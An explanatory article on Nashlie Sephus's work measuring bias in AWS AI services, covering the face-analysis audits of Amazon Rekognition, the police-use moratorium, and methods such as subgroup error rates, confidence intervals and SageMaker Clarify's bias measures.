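# Nashlie Sephus on Measuring Bias and Practising Responsible AI at Amazon Web Services

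## Who Nashlie Sephus is and how the work on fairness began

Nashlie Sephus is an American computer engineer who tests artificial intelligence (AI) services for unfair differences between groups of people. She began this work in 2019 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which rents out computing power and ready-made AI services. She told the Association for Computing Machinery's podcast, ACM ByteCast (2024), that her team evaluates the models behind those services, which handle speech, text, images and video. Other organisations build products on AWS, so a fault in one of its services can affect many people who have never dealt with Amazon.

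Sephus also explains in public how to look for bias, including in a 2020 keynote at AWS's yearly conference, re:Invent. Almost all her public statements about fairness date from her time at Amazon, and some come from Amazon's own events and websites.

### Career

Sephus comes from Jackson, Mississippi. She took a degree in computer engineering at Mississippi State University in 2007 and a doctorate at Georgia Tech in 2014, according to the Defense Science Board's biography *Nashlie Sephus*. Her field was digital signal processing, which extracts patterns from recorded signals, and her dissertation was about how software can separate and identify the instruments in a music recording. She told ACM ByteCast that the same mathematics finds patterns in speech, images and video once the data is in the right format, which helps explain how she went from working on sound to working on faces.

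While finishing her studies at Georgia Tech, Sephus wrote the first prototype for Partpic, an Atlanta startup whose app identified screws and bolts from photographs. She later became its chief technology officer. Amazon bought Partpic in 2016 and launched the technology in its shopping app in June 2018.

Sephus moved to face technology the next year. In a 2019 interview with the CodeNewbie Podcast, a few months into the job, she called her new group the AWS AI Ethics Team and its project "Fairness and Faces". Her role combined machine learning with public policy and some work with public relations, so from the start the people who measured bias also worked with those who answered Amazon's critics.

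Her titles since then overlap somewhat:

- In 2019 she was an applied science manager. In September 2021 the engineering magazine The Institute (2021) still described her as an applied scientist with a managing role.
- Around 2021 she became a technology evangelist, someone who presents a company's technology to outside audiences. An undated biography, blackcomputeHER's *Dr. Nashlie H. Sephus*, gives the order of the two posts: former manager, recently promoted evangelist.
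- By about 2023 she was a principal applied scientist, the title in the Defense Science Board biography. The host of ACM ByteCast still called her an evangelist in 2024, while the show notes from ACM ByteCast have "principal AI scientist".
- Also by about 2023, she was a member of the Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon on science and technology. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of several advisory panels, this board among them, according to Raw Story's *'Bold changes': Pete Hegseth ousts more top Pentagon advisors amid 'wholesale' shake-up*. The order allowed individual exceptions, and the Pentagon did not say whether it had made any, as Maher (2025), in *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*, reported. In January 2026 the War Department (2026) announced that it would merge the board into a new one.

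*Nonprofit Bridges the Technology Gap* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 24 January 2025) described Sephus as an AI scientist at AWS, and is the latest firmly dated evidence of her post there. She also founded and runs The Bean Path, a nonprofit in Jackson that gives residents and small businesses technical help and training.

### The car that misheard a southern accent

Asked in a 2024 interview what had drawn her to the subject of bias, Sephus described an internship at Delphi, a car-parts company that designed Bluetooth radios for Toyota Camrys and other cars. She worked there around 2007 or 2008, between her first degree and graduate school. Drivers dialled a phone number by saying it aloud. Sephus was working in the Midwest with a southern accent, and the system kept getting certain digits wrong when she spoke them, so her colleagues used her voice to test it.

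She found this funny, but she noticed that the product was nearly useless to her, since she could not reliably dial her mother's number. This led her to ask about the designers, "who do they have in mind?"

This is one person's recollection of one voice, with no error counts, so it doesn't show how other southern speakers fared. Still, her colleagues were right to keep testing with the speaker for whom the system failed.

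Sephus gave a similar example on the CodeNewbie Podcast in 2019. When she had a bright window behind her on video calls, the camera usually showed her face as a silhouette, though it worked pretty well for lighter-skinned colleagues. In Amazon Science's profile *Amazon scientist Dr. Nashlie Sephus focuses on ensuring accuracy in machine learning*, which the magazine Women of Color dates to April 2020, she described herself as "a black woman with a southern accent" who knew these technologies as both a scientist and a consumer.

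### Models, faces and unwanted bias

Systems that recognise speech or images usually rely on a trained model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. To build one that tells different kinds of bolt apart, engineers collect and label pictures of each kind instead of writing out rules. The computer then adjusts many internal numbers until its guesses match the labels as often as possible. Engineers then test the model on pictures it was not trained on. For each picture, it returns a label and usually a confidence score.

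Partpic shows how much a model depends on its training examples. The first prototype used only 10 to 20 pictures of each part, for probably fewer than a hundred parts. The web did not have enough good pictures of bolts, so the team took its own, varying the angle and lighting to anticipate customers' photos. From some angles a carriage bolt looks very much like a hex bolt, and telling such pairs apart took more and better pictures than telling a car from a truck would. Similarly, a model trained on few or badly labelled examples of some kind of face will tend to make more mistakes on faces of that kind.

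A system has unwanted bias when it treats groups differently, or performs differently for them, for no reason relevant to its task. An English speech recogniser doesn't need to understand Finnish, but it has an unwanted bias if it fails on English digits spoken in a southern accent, because southerners also need to make phone calls. Sephus told ACM ByteCast that equal error rates across every group are very difficult to achieve, and that a system with some bias is usually acceptable as long as the bias is not unwanted. That seems right as engineering, but somebody has to decide which differences count as unwanted, and with a commercial product the seller normally decides first.

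The argument over Amazon's software also depended on the distinction between two uses of face technology. *Face analysis* predicts an attribute of the person in a picture, such as gender or whether they are smiling. *Face recognition* compares faces to establish identity, as when police check a suspect's photograph against a database of mugshots, so a mistake can put the wrong name on a suspect. For both, the user can set a confidence threshold, the score an answer must reach before the user acts on it. In face recognition, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed ones.

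### Two audits of commercial face analysis

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the first audit, *Gender Shades*, in 2018. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) only on classifying faces as male or female.

The existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru made a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the portraits by gender and skin type, counting the upper three points of a six-point scale from dermatology as darker skin. This gave them four subgroups, meaning groups of people who share two or more attributes. Then they ran every portrait through every product and counted the errors in each subgroup.

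Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 to find out whether publicly naming companies had led them to improve. They used the same portraits to retest the three companies from *Gender Shades*, and added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller American firm. They published the results in January 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

The table gives the percentage of faces in each subgroup that each product misclassified.

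| Company | Audit | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2018 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Microsoft | 2019 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| IBM | 2018 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| IBM | 2019 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Face++ | 2018 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Face++ | 2019 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Amazon | 2019 | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
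| Kairos | 2019 | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |

The three companies that *Gender Shades* had named all did much better when they were tested again, especially on darker-skinned women. Amazon's results resembled theirs from the year before. Its product had an overall error rate of 8.7%, which a buyer might have thought tolerable, but roughly 85 of its 110 errors were on darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of the portraits. It made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

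In the 2024 interview, Sephus said that *Gender Shades* had pointed out disparities in commercial services "including Amazon". That is slightly wrong, since only the follow-up paper covered Amazon. The two papers are easy to confuse because they share an author and a set of photographs. But her main point is correct: outside researchers had found a large gap in Amazon's product shortly before she joined the team.

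The audits were limited by their use of official portraits, which are easier to analyse than most pictures a customer would submit. The papers could also show only that a gap existed, not what caused it. Sephus says her team traced the problem at Amazon to hair length, which nobody there had expected.

### Amazon's dispute with the auditors

Amazon rejected the follow-up within days. In January 2019, Matt Wood, then general manager of AI at AWS, wrote on the company's blog that the audit had tested face analysis, so it could not show how accurate Amazon Rekognition, the AWS image and video service, was at face recognition. He added that the researchers had used an old version, which Amazon had updated in November 2018. According to Wood, Amazon had tested the newer version on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in the accuracy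 of gender classification. It had also tested face recognition separately at a threshold of 99%, the level it recommended to police, and found no false matches.

Buolamwini replied that if one of a company's face products shows bias, the others are unlikely to be completely free of it, and she pressed Amazon for results by subgroup. That spring, a group of AI researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit in an open letter. They argued that face analysis and face recognition are closely related technically, noted that no law required police to use the recommended threshold, and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

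Amazon was right that gender classification and face recognition are different tasks, and that a 31.4% error rate on gender does not show how often Rekognition would identify the wrong suspect. But Raji and Buolamwini had reported on gender classification, which Amazon also sold, so the objection did not apply to their result. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported tests of 189 face recognition algorithms, which did not include Rekognition because Amazon had not submitted it. Many of the algorithms tested also had disparities, with false match rates that differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten or more.

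The complaint about the old version is harder to judge. Amazon may well have improved the product by November, but it described its own test by ethnic group and did not publish error rates for darker-skinned women, the subgroup that mattered most, so outsiders could not check. Sephus later held her own team to a stricter standard, at least in principle. The 2020 Amazon Science profile reports that she wanted tests of Rekognition to be as reproducible as academic experiments.

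Her 2024 account is also hard to reconcile with Wood's. She said that Amazon called her to the face team to investigate, and that the team was able to "mitigate those biases and disparities in certain groups". She gave no figures and did not say which version she meant. But if the November 2018 update had already removed the gap, it is unclear what was left for her to mitigate in 2019.

### The halt on police use of Rekognition

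On 10 June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition technology. It said it hoped Congress would pass suitable rules during that year, but made no concession about error rates. Organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using Rekognition, including Marinus Analytics, a customer mentioned in Amazon Science's profile of Sephus two months earlier. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice.

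Under AWS's service terms, the halt applies only to police use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Police may still use the feature to search for missing people.

In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the US Justice Department had listed an FBI project involving Rekognition in its inventory of AI uses. Amazon replied that it had not relaxed the moratorium and that the listing did not show a breach, since many of Rekognition's features do not involve faces. The moratorium was still in force at the time of that reply, with no end date.

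## How Sephus says bias should be measured

Sephus has no single written procedure for measuring bias. Her fullest accounts are the slides for *Responsible AI in Practice* (Sephus, 2022), a talk she gave as an AWS evangelist, and her 2024 interview with ACM ByteCast. Together they describe a process in which a team chooses the groups it will compare, splits them into subgroups and compares error rates. The team then allows for confidence thresholds and chance, looks for the cause of any gap, and corrects it.

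The approach is also used outside Amazon. In 2021 Sephus gave the fairness overview, *Fairness-aware ML*, in a conference tutorial with Kenthapadi, Packer and colleagues (2021), who came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### From groups to subgroups

The slides list attributes that might define a group, among them skin tone, age, dialect, health and religion. An average over a whole group can hide a problem, so Sephus advises checking subgroups too. Her examples in the 2024 interview were women in the US who are not native English speakers, and people in a certain zip code who earn a certain amount. She said disparities tend to show up in the error rates of such subgroups, and that digging deeper reveals more of them.

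Her slides illustrate this with 16 single and 16 married people. Each group gets 7 good outcomes, which could be loan approvals, and 9 bad ones, so marital status seems to make no difference. The slides then also divide the same people by employment, which makes four subgroups. Two of them get 7 good outcomes out of 10 each, and the other two get 0 out of 6 each.

Checking employment alone might not reveal this either. Suppose the favoured subgroups are single people with jobs and married people without them. Then employed people and unemployed people each get 7 out of 16 as well. Only checking marital status and employment together shows that some applicants have no chance.

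Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, called this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. In their example, a model accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of all men, women, black people and white people, yet it rejects every black woman. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common techniques for correcting bias often met their targets for single groups while leaving substantial gaps between subgroups.

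### Which rates should be equal

The marriage example compares shares of good outcomes. It can't give error rates because it doesn't record who should have had a good outcome. The slides name three fairness criteria but give no formulas. In the usual definitions below, A is a person's group, Y is the true answer (1 if the person would repay a loan) and Ŷ is the model's decision (1 if it approves the loan).

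- *Equality of opportunity* requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) to be the same for every group a. Among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan.
- *Demographic parity* requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) to be the same for every group. The same share of each group gets a loan, whether or not they would repay.
- *Fairness through unawareness* requires only that the model does not receive A as an input. It is a rule about the model's design, so there is no rate to compute.

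These criteria can conflict. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A lender that predicts repayment perfectly approves only those people. This satisfies equality of opportunity, since everyone who would repay gets a loan, but it violates demographic parity, since the approval rates are 60% and 30%. To equalize the rates while still approving everyone who would repay, the lender would have to approve 30 people in the second group who would default. If it approved 45 from each group instead, it would turn away 15 people in the first who would repay and still lend to 15 in the second who would default.

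Unawareness is a weak safeguard, because other inputs can reveal the missing one. A lender that deletes marital status may still infer it from a joint bank account. Unawareness can also make the other two criteria harder to meet. If good borrowers in one group tend to get lower scores, a lender that uses a single cut-off will approve fewer of them, and it can't set a different cut-off for that group without knowing who is in it.

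Sephus tells teams to select a fairness approach for each use, and the slides call success "use case specific". That is sensible, but a company could choose the criterion its product already meets. A claim of fairness therefore means little unless the company also says which criterion it used and why.

### Chance and error bars

Among the slides' lessons is that measuring bias requires error bars, which show how far a result might be off by chance. They don't prescribe a formula. A common choice for rates is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate and n the number of people, the 95% interval runs between

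(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when p is zero because it would put the true rate for the unlucky subgroups at exactly 0%, based on six people. The Wilson formula gives more believable results for the marriage example.

| People | Good outcomes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All single people, or all married people | 7 of 16 | 44% | 23% to 67% |
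| Each favoured subgroup | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| Each other subgroup | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% to 39% |

The observed rates are 70 percentage points apart, but the intervals for the subgroups almost touch. With 6 good outcomes instead of 7, the favoured subgroup's interval would start at 31% and overlap the other. With ten times as many people and the same rates, the intervals would be clearly separate, at 60% to 78% and 0% to 6%. The example in the slides shows well why subgroups matter, but a real audit would need more people to report the size of the gap.

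### How a threshold changes the gap

Sephus also wants teams to take confidence thresholds into account. The invented figures below show why. They describe a face recognition system tested on two groups, using 1,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people for each group.

| Threshold | Missed matches, group A | Missed matches, group B | False matches, group A | False matches, group B |
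|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 80% | 50 | 150 | 5 | 12 |
| 99% | 200 | 450 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% cuts the gap in false matches from 40 to 1 but widens the gap in missed matches from 20 to 250. A police force worried about wrongful arrests and a charity searching for missing children would therefore reach different conclusions about the same system. A good result at 99%, the level Amazon recommended to police, also does not apply to a customer who sets a lower threshold.

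### Hair length as a cause of errors

A gap in error rates does not show what caused it. On ACM ByteCast, Sephus attributed the gap in Amazon's face analysis to hair length, but she has not given error rates by hair length or described the test.

An experiment by other researchers suggests how such a test could work. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, started from a weakness in the parliamentary portraits used in *Gender Shades*. Very few of the men had long hair, and almost none of the lighter-skinned women had short hair. If a model mistakes short-haired women for men, its errors on such a collection can look as if they were caused by skin colour.

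To separate the two, the researchers used a program that generates realistic faces of people who do not exist. Human annotators rated 5,000 of these faces, and the researchers used the ratings to learn how to alter particular attributes. They then made 1,000 sets of eight matched faces. Each set covered every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, with other features kept roughly constant. Since a generated face has no true gender, five annotators judged how each picture looked. After removing ambiguous or fake-looking pictures, and then children and teenagers, the researchers had 5,335 faces left.

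The team trained two gender classifiers on public collections of photographs. On a replica of the parliamentary portraits, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the generated faces, changing skin tone had a negligible effect. Short hair raised the error rate for women, but hair length hardly mattered for men. A regression, which estimates each attribute's effect while holding the others fixed, also showed significant effects for gender, age, facial hair and makeup.

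Based on these results, Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data. An engineer going by the portraits would instead add more darker-skinned women.

The researchers describe flaws in their experiment. Their generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long hair did not cause more errors on men. It also tended to add earrings when it made a darker-skinned face look female. A classifier could use the earrings as a clue, which might hide a real difficulty with darker-skinned women.

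Sephus is not an author of the paper, and it did not test Amazon's product. All four authors had an AWS affiliation, either alongside a university one or instead of it. One of them, Pietro Perona, had given a talk on bias that Sephus praised in 2019. The paper makes her account more plausible, but it is not a substitute for her team's own results.

Two years earlier, IBM researchers Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested IBM's commercial classifier on their own version of the portraits in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They too found that changing skin tone alone made little difference, and that 29 of 33 misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on women.

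| Hair | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

Hair length is clearly correlated with accuracy here, but darker-skinned women did worse even when their hair was the same length. The researchers then cropped out the hair and trained new classifiers on the faces alone. The gap persisted, with one classifier correctly classifying 66% of darker-skinned women and 81% of lighter-skinned women. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that hair was not the cause of the gap, and pointed to differences around the lips, eyes and cheeks, including makeup. That goes a little too far, since a classifier trained without hair can't show how much another one relies on it. Still, the cropping test makes it unlikely that hair length was the whole cause in general, whatever Sephus's team found in Amazon's product.

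Hairstyle also matters in face recognition. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) found that hairstyle largely accounts for the lower accuracy on women's faces.

A test for hair length depends on someone's judgement of what counts as short. In CodeNewbie's *How do you create visual recognition software ethically and responsibly* in 2019, Sephus said that such labels are relative and that annotators need careful guidelines. In a later Georgia Tech Alumni Association article, which also used short-haired women as its example, she asked whether anyone should be detecting gender at all if they can only do it visually, a question that lower error rates would not answer.

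### Correcting a gap with unequal data

Sephus told ACM ByteCast that collecting the same number of training examples from each group does not always treat the groups equally, because some groups are harder for a model to learn.

Sephus distinguishes equity in data from equality. Equity means that each group gets as much data as the model needs to perform the task. Her example came from a workshop on recognising handwritten digits, where the participants' model kept confusing 1 and 7. They added training examples of only those two digits, and the model stopped confusing them without getting worse at the other eight. She gave no error rates, and digits are an easy case because anyone can write more of them. But the same idea applies to the work on hair, where balancing the number of men and women would not supply the missing short-haired women.

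Another correction is to build a separate model for each group. Sephus rules this out in her slides as "against law (in USA)" and cites no statute. She is right about some important uses but wrong in general. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex or marital status, among other things, so separate lending models for single and married applicants would very probably break it. But the same act lets a statistically sound credit-scoring system consider age, as long as it does not count old age against an applicant.

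Neither act contains a general ban on separate models for labelling photographs. Muthukumar and colleagues suggested studying separate classifiers for demographic groups as a remedy for unequal accuracy. Whether a company may use them depends on the purpose and the attribute.

### More subgroups than data

Sephus's advice to keep digging is hard to follow across many attributes at once. One sentence in her slides names 14 kinds of attribute. If each had only two values, there would be 16,384 possible combinations, and a test set of 16,384 people would contain an average of one person per combination.

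Kearns and colleagues regard the shortage of data as a smaller obstacle than the search for the worst-treated subgroup. With d attributes there are 2^d groups, but the number of examples needed to estimate all their rates to within an error ε grows only in proportion to d/ε². The researchers proved that the search is as hard as a learning problem for which nobody should expect a fast method that always works, although ordinary machine learning techniques often do well in practice.

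However, their estimate of the data needed is for errors as a share of the whole population. A subgroup that makes up 1% of a test set of 1,000 has ten members, so its own error rate is about as uncertain as the rates in the marriage example.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a team tests 20 independent subgroups that the model treats equally, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent disparity. A team that tests many subgroups should therefore use a stricter standard for each one, or check any disparities it finds on new data. Sephus suggests choosing which subgroups to test first based on the context in which the model will be used. That makes the work feasible, but a team that tests only the subgroups it already worries about could miss an unexpected cause, such as hair length.

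Often the team doesn't know who belongs to which subgroup. Federal credit rules generally forbid lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages. Companies can recruit volunteers who describe themselves, or have annotators judge from photographs, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did. But annotators can only report how a person looks to them, and a photograph is little help in judging attributes such as employment or religion.

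### Subgroup tests on language models

Researchers who study language models can avoid part of this problem by writing the attributes into the prompt, which lets them create as many examples of each subgroup as they like. But they are then measuring how a model responds to a described person, which may differ from how it serves a real one.

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two measures to summarise many comparisons. One multiplies the gap between a subgroup's rate of favourable answers and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population. The other, differential fairness, uses the ratio between the rates of any two subgroups. In Sephus's marriage example, the first measure gives 0.08 for every subgroup, which shows that it can make a small subgroup's total exclusion look minor. The second is infinite because one subgroup's rate is zero, but a single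 good outcome among that subgroup's six would lower the ratio to 4.2, so one person's result can change this measure drastically.

*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) audits the explanations that four language models write for Indian and American students. It reports both an average deviation and the largest difference between student profiles. A low average with a high maximum suggests that a few profiles bear most of the harm.

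Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) test the usual method most directly in *LLM GerryMandering*. They wrote 10,000 fictional Indian personas that varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion, and had 13 open models answer 82 questionnaire items about each persona. This gave them 738 pairs of identities with at least 50 personas each.

Many audits report a special bias against a combination of identities if the model treats it worse than either identity alone. Rahul and colleagues show that this rule is faulty. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If these two biases simply combine, the model's ratings of a Muslim woman will be √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the starting point. That is further than for either identity alone, so the audit would report a special bias where there are only two separate ones.

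Their alternative predicts the model's answers for each combination of identities by adding the identities' separate effects, then tests whether the actual answers differ from the prediction. They tried both methods on 150 artificial datasets in which no identities interacted. The usual rule, with its usual statistical test, wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset, compared with 0.09 for the new method. When they added interactions to the data, the new method found 84% of them, compared with 32% for the usual rule with an improved test. The new method was less reliable when answers were rounded to a questionnaire's scale, wrongly flagging at least one combination in about 20% of datasets.

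On the 13 real models, it flagged 3.0% of combinations on average. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the largest effect in every model. When the researchers compared personas that differed only in identity, they also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 models. The main sample was too sparse to detect this interaction.

These results don't show that the other 97% of combinations are fair. Someone who suffers two separate biases is still worse off than someone who suffers one, and Sephus's comparison of subgroup error rates would correctly show this. When a team looks for the cause, it can work on each attribute separately if the two biases merely add up, but if they interact, it needs data on people who have both attributes.

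## Where the checks go when a model is built and used

A bias measurement describes one version of a model on one set of data. In her slides, Sephus contrasts machine learning with ordinary software to explain why such a measurement can soon go out of date. Engineers specify a machine learning system with datasets rather than in words. Customers should test it themselves, which they don't expect to do with ordinary software. A new release of ordinary software should do at least as well as the old one on every input, whereas a new release of a machine learning system does at least as well overall but can do worse on some inputs.

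An overall improvement can hide worse results for one group. In an invented example, a company tests a speech recogniser on 900 people with a common accent and 100 with a rarer one, and it fails for 10% of each group. The next version fails for 6% of the people with the common accent and 20% of those with the rarer one. Total failures drop from 100 to 74, but failures among people with the rarer accent double from 10 to 20.

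Updates to ordinary software often break things that used to work, but engineers can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code. Retraining a model changes many internal numbers at once, and nobody can tell by reading them which speakers the new version will work less well for, so the team has to repeat its tests on every new version.

### From defining the task to release

Sephus's list of good practice starts before the team has any data. The team sets the product's goals, works out whom it will affect, brings in the right people and selects a fairness approach. In her slides, Sephus also asks how the team will limit harm to groups the service works poorly for. It is best to ask this early, while the team can still narrow or drop the product.

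The next step is to prepare the data, where Sephus stresses the labels. She told ACM ByteCast that in 2019 her team looked at many off-the-shelf datasets and found missing data and annotations that were "just flat out wrong". Companies had already built products on such datasets, so the mistakes could spread. She recommends training the annotators, considering whether they are diverse enough, and checking that they agree. But annotators who all find an accent unfamiliar may agree on the wrong transcription.

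Wrong labels also make test results unreliable. If 10% of the yes-or-no labels for one group are wrong, a perfect model will appear to have a 10% error rate on that group, while a model that has learned the annotators' mistakes will appear to do better. A team that finds a gap in error rates between groups should therefore recheck some labels before it changes the model.

After training, the team compares groups and subgroups as described in the previous section. Sephus acknowledges that teams are short of time, money, staff and data, but her slides give no method for ranking the tests beyond advice to consider the context of use. A team could sensibly start with the groups that a mistake would harm most and those with the least training data. For a system that transcribes emergency calls, callers with less common accents would be among the first groups to test.

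Testing continues after release because of drift, a change in a model's behaviour as its input data changes. For example, incomes in a region may fall after a lender has trained its model. Sephus advises teams to monitor continuously and to decide in advance how they will escalate problems. Each corrected version of the model needs testing too.

### The 2020 keynote and SageMaker Clarify

SageMaker is AWS's service for building, training and running models. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* that, before Clarify, SageMaker customers had to do much of this checking by hand. Customers wrote their own code to measure bias, pieced together open-source packages, compiled reports from screenshots and repeated the tests after release. Clarify was meant to do this work inside SageMaker.

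Clarify was one of nine additions to SageMaker that Amazon (2020) announced on 8 December 2020 during re:Invent, held online that year. Swami Sivasubramanian, vice president of Amazon Machine Learning, led the keynote. Timestamps in *re:Invent 2020 Liveblog* (Barr, Beeby and Roberts, 2020) show that Sephus appeared by video a minute after the Clarify announcement. She talked about using the tool to reduce bias, and about seven minutes later the keynote had moved on to another product.

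TechTarget's *Amazon SageMaker Clarify aims to mitigate bias in machine learning* (2020) explains that developers choose attributes to examine, and Clarify checks the data before training and the model afterwards. It then reports how much each attribute contributed to the model's output. Sephus said this could help a model's users "better understand why a model is making a certain prediction". Matt Wood, who had defended Rekognition against the 2019 audit, then demonstrated the new tools by predicting how danceable songs were. Computing's *AWS' new tool is designed to mitigate AI bias* also mentions an Amazon recruitment tool that had been biased against women.

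Sephus presented Clarify, but the documents credit other people with building it. The paper by Hardt and colleagues has 21 authors, including all nine inventors named in the patent application, *Staged Bias Measurements In Machine Learning Pipelines* (Das, Donini and colleagues, 2022). Sephus is on neither list, though Krishnaram Kenthapadi, who gave the 2021 tutorial with her, is on both.

Colleagues gave later re:Invent sessions on responsible AI. AWS lists Michael Kearns and Peter Hallinan as the 2023 speakers, and the write-up *AWS re:Invent 2025* lists Mike Diamond of AWS and Lewis Baker of the job site Indeed.

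### Measuring a gap before and after training

Clarify compares a group that may be disadvantaged, d, with everyone else, a. In the formulas below, n is the total number of people, and n_a and n_d are the numbers in each group. The symbols q_a and q_d are the shares of each group with a good outcome in the data, and q̂_a and q̂_d are the shares to whom the model gives one.

- *Class imbalance*, CI = (n_a − n_d)/n, shows how unequal the groups are in size.
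- *Difference in proportions of labels*, DPL = q_a − q_d, is the gap already in the data.
- *Difference in proportions of predicted labels*, DPPL = q̂_a − q̂_d, is the same gap in the model's decisions.
- *Disparate impact*, DI = q̂_d/q̂_a, expresses the gap in the model's decisions as a ratio, with 1 meaning equal rates.

Suppose a bank trains a model on 1,000 past loan decisions and then runs it on the same applicants. One group of applicants, Group B, may be at a disadvantage.

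| | Group A | Group B | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | CI = 600/1,000 = 0.6 |
| Past approvals | 480 (60%) | 80 (40%) | DPL = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Model's approvals | 560 (70%) | 70 (35%) | DPPL = 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35; DI = 0.35/0.70 = 0.5 |

The model approves 630 loans where the bank approved 560, but group B gets ten fewer than before, and its members are now half as likely as group A's to get a loan. A manager who looked only at the total would miss this. Checking only the data would have shown a gap of 0.20 but not the increase to 0.35.

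A class imbalance of 0.6 is not necessarily a fault, since group B may make up a fifth of the bank's customers, but it can still be a warning. Das and colleagues give the example of small business loans, where the records contain very few women because women did not usually apply, and a model may carry that imbalance into its predictions.

Loan size may also explain the gap in past approvals. Suppose that 600 people in group A wanted small loans and 200 wanted large ones, while in group B 50 wanted small loans and 150 wanted large ones. If the bank approved 70% of small loans and 30% of large ones in both groups, the overall approval rates would be 60% for group A and 40% for group B. Another Clarify measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares the groups separately for each loan size and averages the results. In this example it would be zero. The bank could still be at fault if its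 staff had steered group B towards large loans.

None of these measures depends on who would repay. Clarify also offers measures that compare predictions with the labels, including one for equality of opportunity. But the labels here are the bank's past decisions, so a model that copied them exactly would score perfectly on these measures and keep the gap of 0.20. Repayment records would make better labels, though the bank has none for the people it turned down.

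Hardt and colleagues tried the tool on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applications, comparing foreign workers with everyone else. Class imbalance was −0.94, which means about 97% of the applicants were foreign workers. The difference in labels was only −0.055, which the researchers found encouraging, so they trained a model. The difference in its predictions was 0.27, and the disparate impact was 0.73. Together, these figures imply that the model gave a good credit rating to nearly all the other applicants and to 73% of the foreign workers.

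This shows why a team should check again after training, but the comparison group had only about 30 people in the whole collection. If the researchers held back a fifth of the applications for testing, a common choice, the test would have included about six of those people. The Wilson interval for six good ratings out of six starts at 61%, so the apparent gap, for which Hardt and colleagues give no error bars, could be due to chance.

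Computing the measures takes little time or money. For a million examples, the measures available before training took a minute and cost $0.03, and those for a trained model took 14 minutes and cost $0.13. The shortages Sephus describes are therefore more likely to affect other work, such as collecting data and finding causes.

### Explanations and drift alerts

Clarify also estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction (feature attribution). It uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 40% chance of approval. Adding this applicant's income alone raises the figure to 60%, adding the savings alone raises it to 50%, and adding both raises it to 80%. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after savings, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. Savings account for the other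 15 points of the 40-point rise.

Fifty inputs can be combined in more than a quadrillion ways, so Clarify estimates attributions with an approximation called KernelSHAP. The British lender Zopa used Clarify to show its staff which details did most to make an application look fraudulent. An attribution shows which inputs influenced the model, but not whether they should have. If postcodes stand in for ethnicity, the report may rank postcode highly without mentioning ethnicity. In the first few months after launch, 64% of Clarify jobs computed attributions and only 36% measured bias.

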